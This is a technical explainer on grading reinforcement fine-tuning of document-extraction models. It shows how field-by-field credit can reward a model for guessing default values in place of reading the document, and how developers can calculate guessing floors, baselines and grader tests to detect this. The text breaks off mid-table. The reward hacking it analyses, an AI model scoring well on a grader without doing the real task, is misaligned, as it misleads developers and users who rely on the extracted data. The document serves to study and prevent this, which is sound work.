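# Default-value guessing when extraction models are trained on field-by-field credit

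## How field-by-field grading works in reinforcement fine-tuning

Document extraction turns free text, such as an invoice or a press release, into a structured record, which is a set of named fields with a value in each. A developer can use reinforcement learning to tune a language model to do this well on one kind of document. A grader (a program or a second model) compares each record the model produces with a reference record and returns a number called the reward. Training then makes high-reward outputs more likely. Graders commonly award credit field by field, so a record with four of its five values right earns more than a record with two.

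Some values are much more common than others. If most invoices in a collection are in US dollars, a grader that only checks for a match gives a correct currency the same credit whether the model read it off the page or filled it in because dollars are usually right. This kind of credit can reinforce default-value guessing, in which the model reads the easy fields, puts the most frequent value into the hard ones, and still scores fairly well.

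### Sample, grade, update

Reinforcement fine-tuning runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for the company's hosted service, describes the steps: the service samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each with the developer's grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For extraction, the prompt is the document plus a list of the fields wanted. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on one fixed correct answer per document, reinforcement fine-tuning gives the reference record only to the grader, and the training algorithm receives only a number for each response.

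The running example is a made-up collection of invoices in which each record has five fields. Under field-average credit with equal weights, the grader gives each field 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise, then averages the five scores.

| Field | Default value | How often the default is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | USD | 85% |
| Document type | "invoice" | 90% |
| Tax-exempt | false | 95% |
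| Purchase-order number | not stated | 60% |
| Total amount | none of any use | close to 0% |

The percentages are base rates, which measure how often a value is the correct one for its field across the whole dataset. A field's default value is the one with the highest base rate. For the purchase-order number, the default is "not stated". This means that the document contains no such number, not that the model is uncertain, so it can be right or wrong like any other value.

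Now take one document from the collection, a dollar invoice for a taxable sale, with a purchase-order number printed in a side box and a total at the foot of the second page. The model produces four records for it. All four have the right currency, document type and tax status. They differ in the other two fields:

- Record A has both the purchase-order number and the total right, and earns 1.0.
- Record B has the total right but gives the purchase-order number as "not stated". It earns 0.8.
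- Record C has the purchase-order number right and misreads the total. It also earns 0.8.
- Record D gives "not stated" and misreads the total, and earns 0.6.

Group-relative training turns these rewards into a direction for the update by comparing each record with its siblings. Its best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The quantity it computes for each output is the advantage:

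advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean here is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Record A therefore gets an advantage of about +1.4, records B and C get 0, and record D gets about −1.4. The update raises the probability of A, lowers that of D, and leaves B and C roughly where they were. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, which would make the outer figures ±1.2. The signs stay the same.)

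The currency, document type and tax status did not affect the advantages, because all four records agreed on them. Only fields on which the samples differ can steer the update. In the usual setup, a single advantage applies to the whole output, so the training algorithm has no information about which field earned the reward. The update therefore makes Record D's correct currency less likely along with its misread total. Over thousands of documents, such accidents tend to cancel out, leaving whatever raises the average reward.

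### What working graders look like

OpenAI's *Graders* gives an example of field-average credit in which the model must output a name and an email address. One grader scores the name from 0 to 1 by fuzzy text similarity, and another gives the email address 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A multigrader, OpenAI's term for a grader that combines others through a formula, then computes "(name + email) / 2". A correct email address therefore adds 0.5 to the record's score, and the name adds up to 0.5. The formula can also use multiplication, minimum and maximum, so developers don't have to average the fields.

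OpenAI's worked example for reinforcement fine-tuning has a model answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy. One field, "compliant", takes the value yes, no or needs review, and is scored by string comparison. The other is a free-text explanation, which a second language model rates from 0 to 1 against a written rubric. The reward is "0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation", so an output with the right label and an explanation rated 0 still earns half the available reward. This matters because the label is easy to guess in the six sample questions OpenAI prints, where "yes" is correct for four and "no" for none. OpenAI offers these questions only as an illustration, and real compliance questionnaires may be more balanced.

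*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) gives a simple version of field-by-field grading in a few lines of Python. The model pulls facts such as the province, the type of event and the number of people captured out of military press releases from Afghanistan. The grader returns 0 if the output is not a JSON object. Otherwise it returns the share of fields that match the reference. One sample output gets the province, event type and capture count right but the target group and death count wrong, so it earns 3/5. Another has every value right but loses a fifth of its reward because the reference spells the province "paktya" and the model wrote "paktia". The reference's unusual spelling occurs in 197 of the dataset's 4,822 items. Mismatches like this penalize accurate reading, and a model that had learned the reference data's habits would avoid some of them.

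That code can give credit for fields the output leaves out, which matters to anyone copying it. When a field is missing, the lookup returns Python's null value, which matches a null reference. Omitting the field therefore gets the same credit as correctly answering "not stated". In the invoice collection, a model that always omitted the purchase-order number would get full credit for that field on 60% of documents.

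Research systems use richer versions. Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on extraction tasks built from scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and regulatory documents. The reward is the mean of a similarity score for each expected field, and it drops to zero if the output is not valid JSON or lacks required fields. How the grader measures similarity depends on the type of value:

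- For numbers it uses the relative difference.
- For dates it uses the distance in time.
- For text it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
- For lists it pairs up predicted and reference items as well as it can, ignores pairs with a similarity of 0.35 or less, and gives less credit when items are missing or superfluous.

Lenient matching is sensible because the same fact can be worded in several ways, and a strict comparison would penalize harmless differences. But it also gives credit for near misses, so a guess can earn credit without being exactly right. Under exact matching, there is no useful default for an invoice total. Under the simplest lenient rule, where the score is one minus the relative difference, a guess of 900 against a true total of 1,000 earns 0.9. If most invoices in a collection fall within a narrow price range, a typical total becomes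 a useful default.

Extract-0's results also suggest that better formatting can account for most of a gain in reward. On 1,000 held-out tasks, reinforcement learning raised the mean reward from 0.507 to 0.573 and the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 79.9% to 89.0%. Invalid outputs earn nothing, so dividing the mean reward by the valid share gives the average reward per valid output, which rose only from 0.635 to 0.644. The newly valid outputs may belong to harder documents, in which case this comparison understates the improvement in the extracted values. Still, a rising reward alone is weak evidence that a model has become better at finding information in documents.

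Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fill in schemas of the kind used in pharmaceutical manufacturing records. Their content reward is the average of two ratios. The first is the number of keys whose values match the reference exactly, divided by the number of distinct keys in the output and the reference combined. The second is the length of the shorter record divided by the length of the longer. The content reward is 0 if the output does not parse. The model earns a separate reward of 1 if it puts its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, and 0 otherwise.

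The length term gives a record of the right length 0.5 even if every value is wrong. The grader also rounds to one decimal place, which hides small improvements on large records. With twenty keys, each additional correct value adds 0.025, so it takes about four to move the reward by one step. The model still learned to produce well-structured records, but the reward gives a lot of credit for resembling the reference and little for getting any particular value right.

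Neither project, as described, used the textbook advantage formula. Godoy names GRPO as the algorithm but gives an advantage estimate that relies on a separate prediction of future reward. Agarwal and colleagues set each output's advantage to the fraction of the other samples that scored lower. For the four invoice records above, this gives 1 for A, one third each for B and C, and 0 for D. Both variants favor outputs that the grader scores higher, so the incentives in the reward still apply.

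### Why graders give partial credit

Group-relative training learns from differences in score between outputs for the same input. If averaging field scores rewards guessing, one alternative is to reward only records that are correct in every field, but this often gives all of those outputs the same score.

Suppose the model gets each of the five invoice fields right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole record right about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). With four samples per document, as in the sample recipe in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, all four records contain an error for about 72% of documents. If only fully correct records earn a reward, every reward and advantage in those groups is 0, and the computation used on them is wasted. Under field-average credit, all four records earn the same reward only about 2%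 of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a bad scan spoils several fields at once, but the gap is large enough to remain without that assumption.

The providers' guidance is consistent with this. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve by this method, and recommends smooth scores over pass/fail ones. AWS reports that training works poorly when fewer than 5% of examples are positive. AWS also offers an optional feature that predicts how hard each prompt is and, by default, prioritizes those the model gets right about half the time, because groups with mixed results provide the most training signal.

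OpenAI also says that a task should be "guess-proof", and suggests splitting classes into subclasses or replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers. This is hard to do for extraction, because the developer can't choose how many currencies the suppliers use, and a tax-exempt field has only two possible values. Smooth scores also make a task harder to guess-proof, because the partial credit that prevents long runs of zeros also rewards a model for giving a frequent value without reading the document. How much credit can come from guessing, and whether training will converge on it, depend on the base rates, which is also why OpenAI advises against skewed data.

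### Where such tuning is available in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that has the best-documented graders. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner in practice, because OpenAI scheduled o4-mini, the only model the service could tune this way, for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

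Microsoft Foundry has kept a very similar system, with the same main grader types and the same kind of combining formula. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini and, by invitation only, GPT-5 as supported models. Microsoft's retirement schedule, as of mid-2026, lets new customers train o4-mini until October 2026 and existing customers until at least April 16, 2027.

Amazon Bedrock offers a wider choice of models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and customers supply their own reward function. Other companies rent out the hardware and let customers choose the method. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where customers supply the training loop, the loss and the rewards. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes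 a similar arrangement for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

The range of rewards a service accepts matters because the most natural penalty for a wrong value is a negative number. OpenAI gives the range of grades as 0 to 1, although its advice on prompts for model graders mentions returning −1.0. Microsoft states no overall range. For Nova models, AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results* describes the range as typically 0 to 1 but dependent on the customer's function, while AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* specifies only that scores should be normalized. Open-source trainers are less restrictive. Swift's *Reward Function*, for example, describes a repetition penalty that goes down to −1.

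A grader limited to scores from 0 to 1 can still score a wrong value below a blank. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the group-relative advantage unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Field scores of 0 for a wrong value, 0.5 for a blank and 1 for a correct value are therefore equivalent to −1, 0 and 1.

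If field scores can be negative and unparseable JSON earns 0, a model scores higher for broken output than for a record with mostly wrong values. A grader crash can have the same effect, because OpenAI's Python grader returns 0 whenever the code raises an exception. A safe scheme scores malformed output below the worst well-formed record, for instance by scaling field scores to between 0.1 and 1 and reserving 0 for output that does not parse.

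## Calculating what guessing earns before training

Before training, a developer can use the reference records and the grader alone to calculate the guessing floor, which is the highest average reward a policy can get without using the document. A model can reach this floor by outputting the same record for every document, so a score close to it is not evidence that the model is reading the documents.

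### The calculation

When the reward is a weighted average of separate field scores, the best guess for one field doesn't depend on the guesses for the others. The developer can therefore take the fields one at a time:

1. List the possible outputs for the field: every value in the training references, "not stated", an empty string, and omitting the field.
2. Run the grader's own scoring function on each candidate against every training reference, and average the scores.
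3. Keep the candidate with the highest average.
4. Multiply each field's best average by the field's weight, and add up the results.

As a formula, with N training references, weights w that sum to 1, a scoring function s for each field f, and y for the reference value in document i:

floor = Σ_f w_f × max_v [ (1/N) Σ_i s_f(v, y_if) ]

Under exact matching, a candidate value's average score is its base rate, so the best guess is the default value. Guessing the default for each of the five invoice fields gives a floor of (0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.60 + 0) / 5 = 0.66.

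Varying the guesses doesn't help. Suppose 85% of invoices are in dollars and the rest are in euros. A model that randomly answers USD 85% of the time and EUR 15% of the time gets the currency right on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of invoices, compared with 85% for a model that always answers USD.

Counting frequencies is not enough if the grader gives credit for near misses. Suppose the invoice totals were 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, equally common, and the grader scored a total as one minus its relative difference from the reference. A fixed guess of 1,000 would then average 0.88, and the floor for the whole record would rise from 0.66 to 0.84. For numeric fields, a grid of candidates is worth trying as well as the observed values, since the best guess may not occur in any reference. A narrow pass/fail tolerance avoids most of this problem. The preset for amounts in *ExtractBench* (2026),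 a benchmark from Contextual AI, accepts only values within 0.1%, and a fixed guess at a typical total would rarely come that close on real invoices.

If the reward isn't a sum of field scores, the search has to cover whole records. Under exact-record scoring, for example, the floor is the frequency of the most common complete record. For the invoices this is about zero, because hardly any two records share a total. If the total were left out and the other four fields were independent, the default record would be entirely correct for 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 44% of documents. Exact-record scoring therefore keeps the reward for guessing low only if at least one field is hard to guess.

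It is best to choose the defaults on the training references and score them on the test references. This avoids rewarding candidates that did well by luck in a small sample. A large difference between the defaults' training and test scores means the base rates differ between the sets.

### Reading a score against the floor

Suppose a tuned model earns an average reward of 0.80 on the invoices. Guessing earns 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to gain by reading. The model has gained 0.14 of that, so it is 0.14 / 0.34 = 41% of the way from guessing to perfect. Forecasters call this kind of figure a skill score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general form:

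skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a famous example from weather forecasting of why the reference score matters. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
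| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Of the 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. He called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult.

Measured against "always no tornado", Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. His forecasts still contained information, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, so forecasting a tornado when its probability is 28% lowers the expected score. The same can happen with the tax-exempt field, where a model that detects weak signs of an exemption still scores better by answering "false".

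The choice of reference can change the sign of a skill score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, reports a Heidke skill score of 36% for the same table, measured against a forecaster who predicts tornadoes at random but as often as Finley did. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, describes this score as identical to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between annotators. The guide adds that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology, and that long-term averages may be better. For extraction, the best fixed record is the harder reference to beat, and a model can learn to produce it.

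Wheatcroft argues against skill scores partly because a perfect score is often out of reach. In extraction, the cause would usually be illegible scans or errors in the references. If these limit the highest possible invoice score to 0.95, the model has covered 0.14 / 0.29 = 48% of the available distance, not 41%. Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores can be biased in small samples. In an example using squared error, the relative skill of two equally good forecasters should be 0, but its expected value is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with a hundred. When the floor is high, a small change in the number of errors also changes the ratio a lot. For the tax-exempt field, one more error per hundred documents lowers the skill by 0.2.

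It therefore makes sense to report the score and the floor alongside the skill, and to do so for each field. A model would earn exactly 0.80 by reading the total correctly on 70% of invoices and filling in defaults for the other four fields. Its overall skill of 41% would hide a skill of zero on four fields out of five. (As a training reward, skill may work no differently from the raw score.)

### Baselines that see part of the document

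A model that beats the guessing floor has used something in the document, but perhaps only the letterhead. Stronger baselines test for this by choosing a separate default for each group of documents. For example, a supplier baseline fills each field with that supplier's most common value.

Suppose each supplier in the invoice collection always bills in one currency and has one tax status. Suppose also that 60% of the invoices come from suppliers that never print a purchase-order number, and another 25% from suppliers that repeat the same standing order number on every invoice. Guessing from the supplier alone is then right 100% of the time on currency and tax status and 85% of the time on the purchase-order number. If document type stays at 90% and the total at zero, the baseline scores (1 + 0.90 + 1 + 0.85 + 0) / 5 = 0.75. The model's 0.80 is now only 0.05 / 0.25 = 20% of the way from the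 baseline to a perfect score.

| What the baseline sees | What a score above it rules out as a full explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Giving one fixed record for every document |
| Document type | Sorting documents into kinds and filling in the usual values for each kind |
| Supplier | Recognizing the sender and filling in that sender's usual values |
| Template | Recognizing the layout and filling in the values that usually go with it |

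Each document's defaults should be calculated from the other documents in its group. Otherwise a supplier with a single invoice would appear perfectly predictable. If a document is the only one in its group, the baseline can use the overall default.

None of these baselines rules out the possibility that a model has memorized where fields appear. It may have learned that one supplier prints the total in the bottom right corner. Using that position is a form of reading, but it doesn't help with a new layout. *VRDU* (2022), a benchmark for extraction from visually complex documents, calls extraction from a known template trivial for this reason, and notes that companies take on new vendors every year. The remedy is to put all of each supplier's documents in either the training set or the test set.

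Scores can fall considerably when the businesses in the test set don't appear in training. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) found in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* that 75% of the official test receipts in SROIE, a public set of 1,000 scanned receipts, shared a template with a training receipt. Receipts from the same business also carry the same name and address, which are two of the four fields to extract. When the researchers put each business entirely in training or entirely in test, the average F1 score of 14 models fell from 94.3 to 85.6. (F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.) Models that used only the text lost 10.5 points on average, and those that also used the layout or the image lost 7.5. These models labeled words on the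 page, so they couldn't insert a default value that wasn't there, but familiar businesses still inflated their scores.

A developer can also train a model to guess. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for benchmarks that ask questions about images and video. They split the test set into five parts, trained a language model on the questions and answers in four, without the images or video, and scored it on the fifth, repeating until every part had been scored. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video where over half of the counting answers are "2", training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. A random forest, also blind, scored 43.0, while a baseline built from answer frequencies in each task scored 34.0. Learned guesses can therefore score considerably higher than one default per field.

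The same researchers also show that much of the gain from fine-tuning may not depend on the input. They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, which raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model with the video may have learned more from it than that small difference suggests, but the benchmark score can't show whether it did. The equivalent test for extraction would be to train a small model on whatever is known without opening the document, such as the supplier's name, the file name and the date of receipt.

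Guessing may still be possible when such a model scores low. Brown and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound because a stronger model might find more patterns. Some patterns also appear only in combination with a detail from the document. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence supports or contradicts the second. A model that saw only the second sentence got these examples wrong, but adding one noun from the first, "camera", was enough to correct the answers. Similarly, a model could see "GmbH" in the sender's name on an invoice, infer that the company is German or Austrian, and guess euros without finding the currency.

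### How empty fields raise the floor

If a field is usually empty, a model can leave it blank and usually be right, so the score from guessing depends heavily on how the grader treats blanks. Two recent benchmarks treat them in opposite ways.

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name) gives credit for a correct null, the JSON value for an empty field. Leaving the field out counts the same. A value invented for an empty field counts as an error, as does a null where the document has a value. The rule suits the benchmark because inventing values for blank fields is the typical failure on dense forms. It also gives some credit to all-null output. On the benchmark's 169 human-checked forms, annotators marked a location on the page for 84% of the fields, and most of the rest were blank. All-null output would therefore get up to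 about 16% of those fields right, plus any unticked checkboxes where the scorer accepts null in place of "false".

*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark where AI agents fill in forms, excludes from scoring every field that should be empty "to avoid inflating accuracy". Agents therefore get no credit for leaving those fields blank, but they also aren't directly penalized for filling them in.

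The two rules can rank models very differently. Take a form with 20 fields, of which 8 have values and 12 are blank:

| Output | Correct blanks earn credit | Blank fields don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Null in every field | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0/8 = 0 |
| 6 of the 8 values right, all blanks left empty | 18/20 = 0.90 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 6 of the 8 values right, invented values in all 12 blanks | 6/20 = 0.30 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

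Under the first rule, an output with no information scores twice as high as one with six correct values and twelve false ones, which may be reasonable if false entries are harmful. The second rule gives the careful model and the inventive one the same score. Reporting separate figures for filled and blank fields avoids both problems in evaluation. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* similarly separates omissions, where the model misses a value that exists, from hallucinations, where it supplies one that doesn't.

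### List fields

Some fields hold a list, such as the tests on a laboratory report. If the grader measures only recall, extra items don't lower the score, so a model scores highest by listing everything that might be there.

In *MedRepBench*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind to train a model that reads photographs and scans of Chinese medical reports. The model lists each test's name, value, unit, reference range and abnormal-result flag. The reward matches the model's items to the reference items by test name, calculates recall for each of the five attributes, and averages them. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it with GRPO on 800 laboratory reports. Average recall rose from 73.3% to 79.5%.

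The reward formula doesn't penalize long lists. A model could list every common blood test with its usual unit and range, mark them all as normal, and earn much of the credit for four of the five attributes without reading any results. In their evaluation, Shang and colleagues guard against long lists by cutting each output to the number of items in the reference, so the reported gain can't come from longer lists. Some of it could come from better guesses at units and ranges, since the average doesn't show which attributes improved.

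F1 is a common remedy because it also counts the extra items. With tp for correct items, fp for wrong ones and fn for missed ones, F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn). But F1 has a guessing strategy of its own, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose a label applies to a share b of n documents, and a classifier with no information assigns it to c of them. On average bc of these will be correct, so the expected score is:

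expected F1 = 2bc / (bn + c)

The score always increases with c, so the best blind strategy is to assign the label to every document, however rare the label is. That gives a score of 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.18 for a label with a base rate of 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.89 at 80%.

That result is about one label across many documents, but a grader used in training usually calculates F1 within one document, where the best blind list contains only the more common labels. Lipton and colleagues also give a rough cutoff for including a label. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it should include every label whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. This cutoff is never above 50%, so a model tuned for F1 has reason to include items that are more likely wrong than right.

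Suppose a model must list which of ten clause types a contract contains. Four types each appear in 80% of contracts and the other six each appear in 10%, all independently. Listing all ten without reading the contract scores 1.0 under recall but only about 0.54 under F1. Listing just the four common types scores about 0.81 under F1. Switching to F1 stops the model from listing everything, but the model can still score well without reading the contract.

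Lists such as invoice line items have no useful default except the empty list. Its value as a guess depends on how the grader scores an empty output paired with an empty reference. If the grader returns 1, the floor for the field is at least the share of documents with nothing to list. Zhang and colleagues exclude these pairs from the calculation.

### Testing the grader on constructed answers

Searching field by field can miss credit for the record as a whole, such as the length term in Agarwal and colleagues' reward. Writing some deliberately bad answers and grading them is a direct way to find these problems.

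Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe this practice for a model that transcribes document pages. Their reward has 34 terms, and they tested each one on constructed answers before training. One problem they found was in terms that had nothing to compare, for example a table score on a page with no tables. Returning a fixed middle score in such cases gave an empty answer a quarter of the summed score. The tests led to three rules:

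- A term with nothing to compare must return zero.
- A check on order must require some content, because an empty sequence is always in order.
- A check on counts or labels must also require correct placement, because otherwise an answer with everything in the wrong place scores well.

The first rule must be applied carefully in extraction, because an empty field can be the correct answer. If the grader scores both a correct blank and an invented value as zero, the model has no incentive to leave the field empty.

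Penalties need the same tests. Rangapur and colleagues found that a penalty for short output can make an empty page score higher than half a page, so they reduced the credit for short outputs instead. They did have to add a penalty for excess formatting, because their formatting tests measured only recall and a model could raise its score by styling every line.

For the invoice grader, with equal weights and exact matching, a first set of tests could look like this:

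| Constructed answer | Expected average score |
|---|---|
| The reference record itself | 1.0 |
| "Not stated" in every field | 0.12, all from the purchase-order number |
| The default value in every field, and any total | 0.66, the guessing floor |
| An empty JSON object | No more than "not stated" in every field |
| Correct values in the wrong fields | About 0 |

The second row assumes that the other four fields always have a value. A grader that scores list fields needs two more test outputs, one that repeats every correct item and one that lists every possible item. Both should score below the reference record.

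## Predicting what the model will learn from field-average credit

A model that reads the page well gets more credit than one that guesses default values, so field-average credit favors reading when the model can do it. Whether the model learns to read or to guess depends on which record gets the most credit, given what the model can make out on the page, and on whether the sampled records contain enough information for the training algorithm to find that record.

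### The record that earns the most

Suppose the model has a document x and some idea of how likely each possible record is to be correct. Under field-average credit with exact matching, the expected reward for a record r is:

expected reward = Σ_f w_f × P(the correct value of field f is r_f | x)

As with blind guessing, the choice for each field is independent of the other fields, so the best record contains each field's most probable value for any positive weights. Under exact-record scoring, the expected reward is the probability that the whole record is correct, so the best record is the most probable combination of values.

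The two can differ. Imagine an invoice whose scan cuts off the supplier's address. The amounts have a dollar sign, and the other clues leave three possibilities: the supplier is in the US and bills in US dollars (30%), is in Canada and bills in Canadian dollars (40%), or is in Ecuador, which uses the US dollar (30%).

| Output | Expected field-average credit | Expected exact-record score |
|---|---|---|
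| (US, USD) | (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.30 |
| (Canada, CAD) | (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (Ecuador, USD) | (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.30 |
| (Canada, USD) | (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.50 | 0 |

Canada is the most probable country and the US dollar is the most probable currency, so field-average credit favors (Canada, USD), a combination that never occurs. The most probable record, (Canada, CAD), earns the least credit of the four combinations. It would still rank last if a validity check rejected impossible combinations, because both real US-dollar records earn more.

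The two kinds of scoring favor the same record if the fields are independent given the document. They also agree if one complete record has a probability above 50%, because each of its values must then be more probable than any alternative. They can therefore conflict only when the document leaves a lot of doubt, as bad scans often do.

Credit for near misses can even make the least probable value the best answer. Godoy's grader, for instance, scores dates by how close they are to the correct one. Suppose a smudged date could be 1 March (40%), 4 March (20%) or 7 March (40%), and the score falls in proportion to the number of days the answer is off. The best answer is 4 March, because it is off by 2.4 days on average and either of the others by 3.

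### When the default is the best answer available

A model that outputs a default value may still have used the document. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the evidence may be too weak to make any other answer more probable.

Suppose a certain stamp appears on 60% of tax-exempt invoices and 6% of taxable ones. If 5% of invoices are exempt, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 exempt invoices, 30 of them stamped, and 950 taxable ones, 57 of them stamped. A stamped invoice therefore has a 30/87 = 34% chance of being exempt, which is far above the usual 5%, but "false" is still the better answer. For "true" to be the better answer, a clue would have to be more than 19 times as common on exempt invoices as on taxable ones. For a currency field with 85% dollars and 15% euros, a ratio of about 6 is enough. A model that weighs weak clues correctly will therefore often give the same output as a model that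 ignores them.

It is a different matter when the document clearly states another value and the model still gives the default. This loses reward that a good reader would earn. For a poor reader, though, the default may earn more than trying to read. As a rough rule, a field is at risk if the model's accuracy when it tries to read the field is lower than the default's base rate. Here are some made-up accuracies for the invoice fields:

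| Field | Base rate of the default | Accuracy when the model tries to read | Which earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 85% | 92% | Reading |
| Document type | 90% | 88% | Default |
| Tax-exempt | 95% | 90% | Default |
| Purchase-order number | 60% | 55% | Default |
| Total amount | close to 0% | 70% | Reading |

A model that tries to read every field earns 0.79 on average. Switching to defaults for document type, tax status and purchase-order number raises this to 0.81. The increase could hide a serious loss. Suppose the 55% in the table came from finding a quarter of the printed purchase-order numbers and correctly answering "not stated" on three quarters of the invoices without one. After the switch, the model would find none of the printed numbers.

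The rule's prediction is too pessimistic for a model that can sometimes tell when it has read a field correctly. In this example, the model finds the number on 10% of the invoices. If it gave a number only on those and "not stated" on the rest, it would be right 70% of the time, which is better than both policies in the table. The model's reading may also improve during training. The comparison is most useful for picking out fields to watch, and a developer can make it before training by running the starting model on documents with known answers.

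### Copying the spread of answers or choosing one

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning favor different behavior when the model can't determine a value. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 85% of pages that don't indicate a currency use USD and 15% use EUR, the best prediction has those same probabilities, and sampling from the model will produce both values. With a reward for correct answers, the model scores highest on average by always answering USD. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove rare values that the model produced after supervised fine-tuning.

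Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested both methods on Llama 2 7B with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They treated a question as more unfamiliar the worse the model had answered it before tuning. In one supervised run, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, each model's predictions approached the same split as the answers to its unfamiliar training questions.

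For the reinforcement learning runs, they added a fifth option for abstaining. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and earned 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Accordingly, as the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed more often, and the other abstained more often. The researchers found the same pattern on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options.

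This is good evidence that the reward determines what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't show a model settling on one default, because the correct letters were evenly spread, so no letter was a better guess than the others. The prompts also didn't contain the knowledge the models lacked, whereas an invoice usually contains the answer.

Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns the best blind answer for the unfamiliar examples alone, since it can already answer the familiar ones. If so, the relevant base rate for extraction is the one among the documents that are hard for the model. If most of the illegible invoices come from a German supplier that bills in euros, the model might learn to answer EUR whenever a scan is bad, even though 85% of all invoices are in dollars. It is therefore worth calculating the defaults separately for the documents that the starting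 model gets wrong.

Many training setups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty, which preserves some of the original spread. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, use the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(expected reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model that can't see the currency starts by answering USD 85% of the time and EUR 15% of the time. With five equally weighted fields, USD scores 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.14 more than EUR on average. The best policy then answers USD 90% of the time at β = 0.3 and 99.5% of the time at β = 0.04. Group-relative training also rescales the rewards, so the relevant values of β will differ in practice. Most current recipes set β to 0, according to Li, Zheng and colleagues, and then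 nothing in the objective keeps the model from dropping the rarer value.

### How training can settle on a default too early

Even when reading would earn more, training may not get there. Group-relative training can reinforce only what the model happens to sample, and it usually applies one advantage to the whole record. Consider four samples for a dollar invoice that has a purchase-order number in a side box:

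| Sample | Purchase-order number | Other four fields | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Document type wrong | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| 2 | "Not stated" | All correct | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| 3 | "Not stated" | All correct | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Misread | Total wrong | 0.6 | −1.73 |

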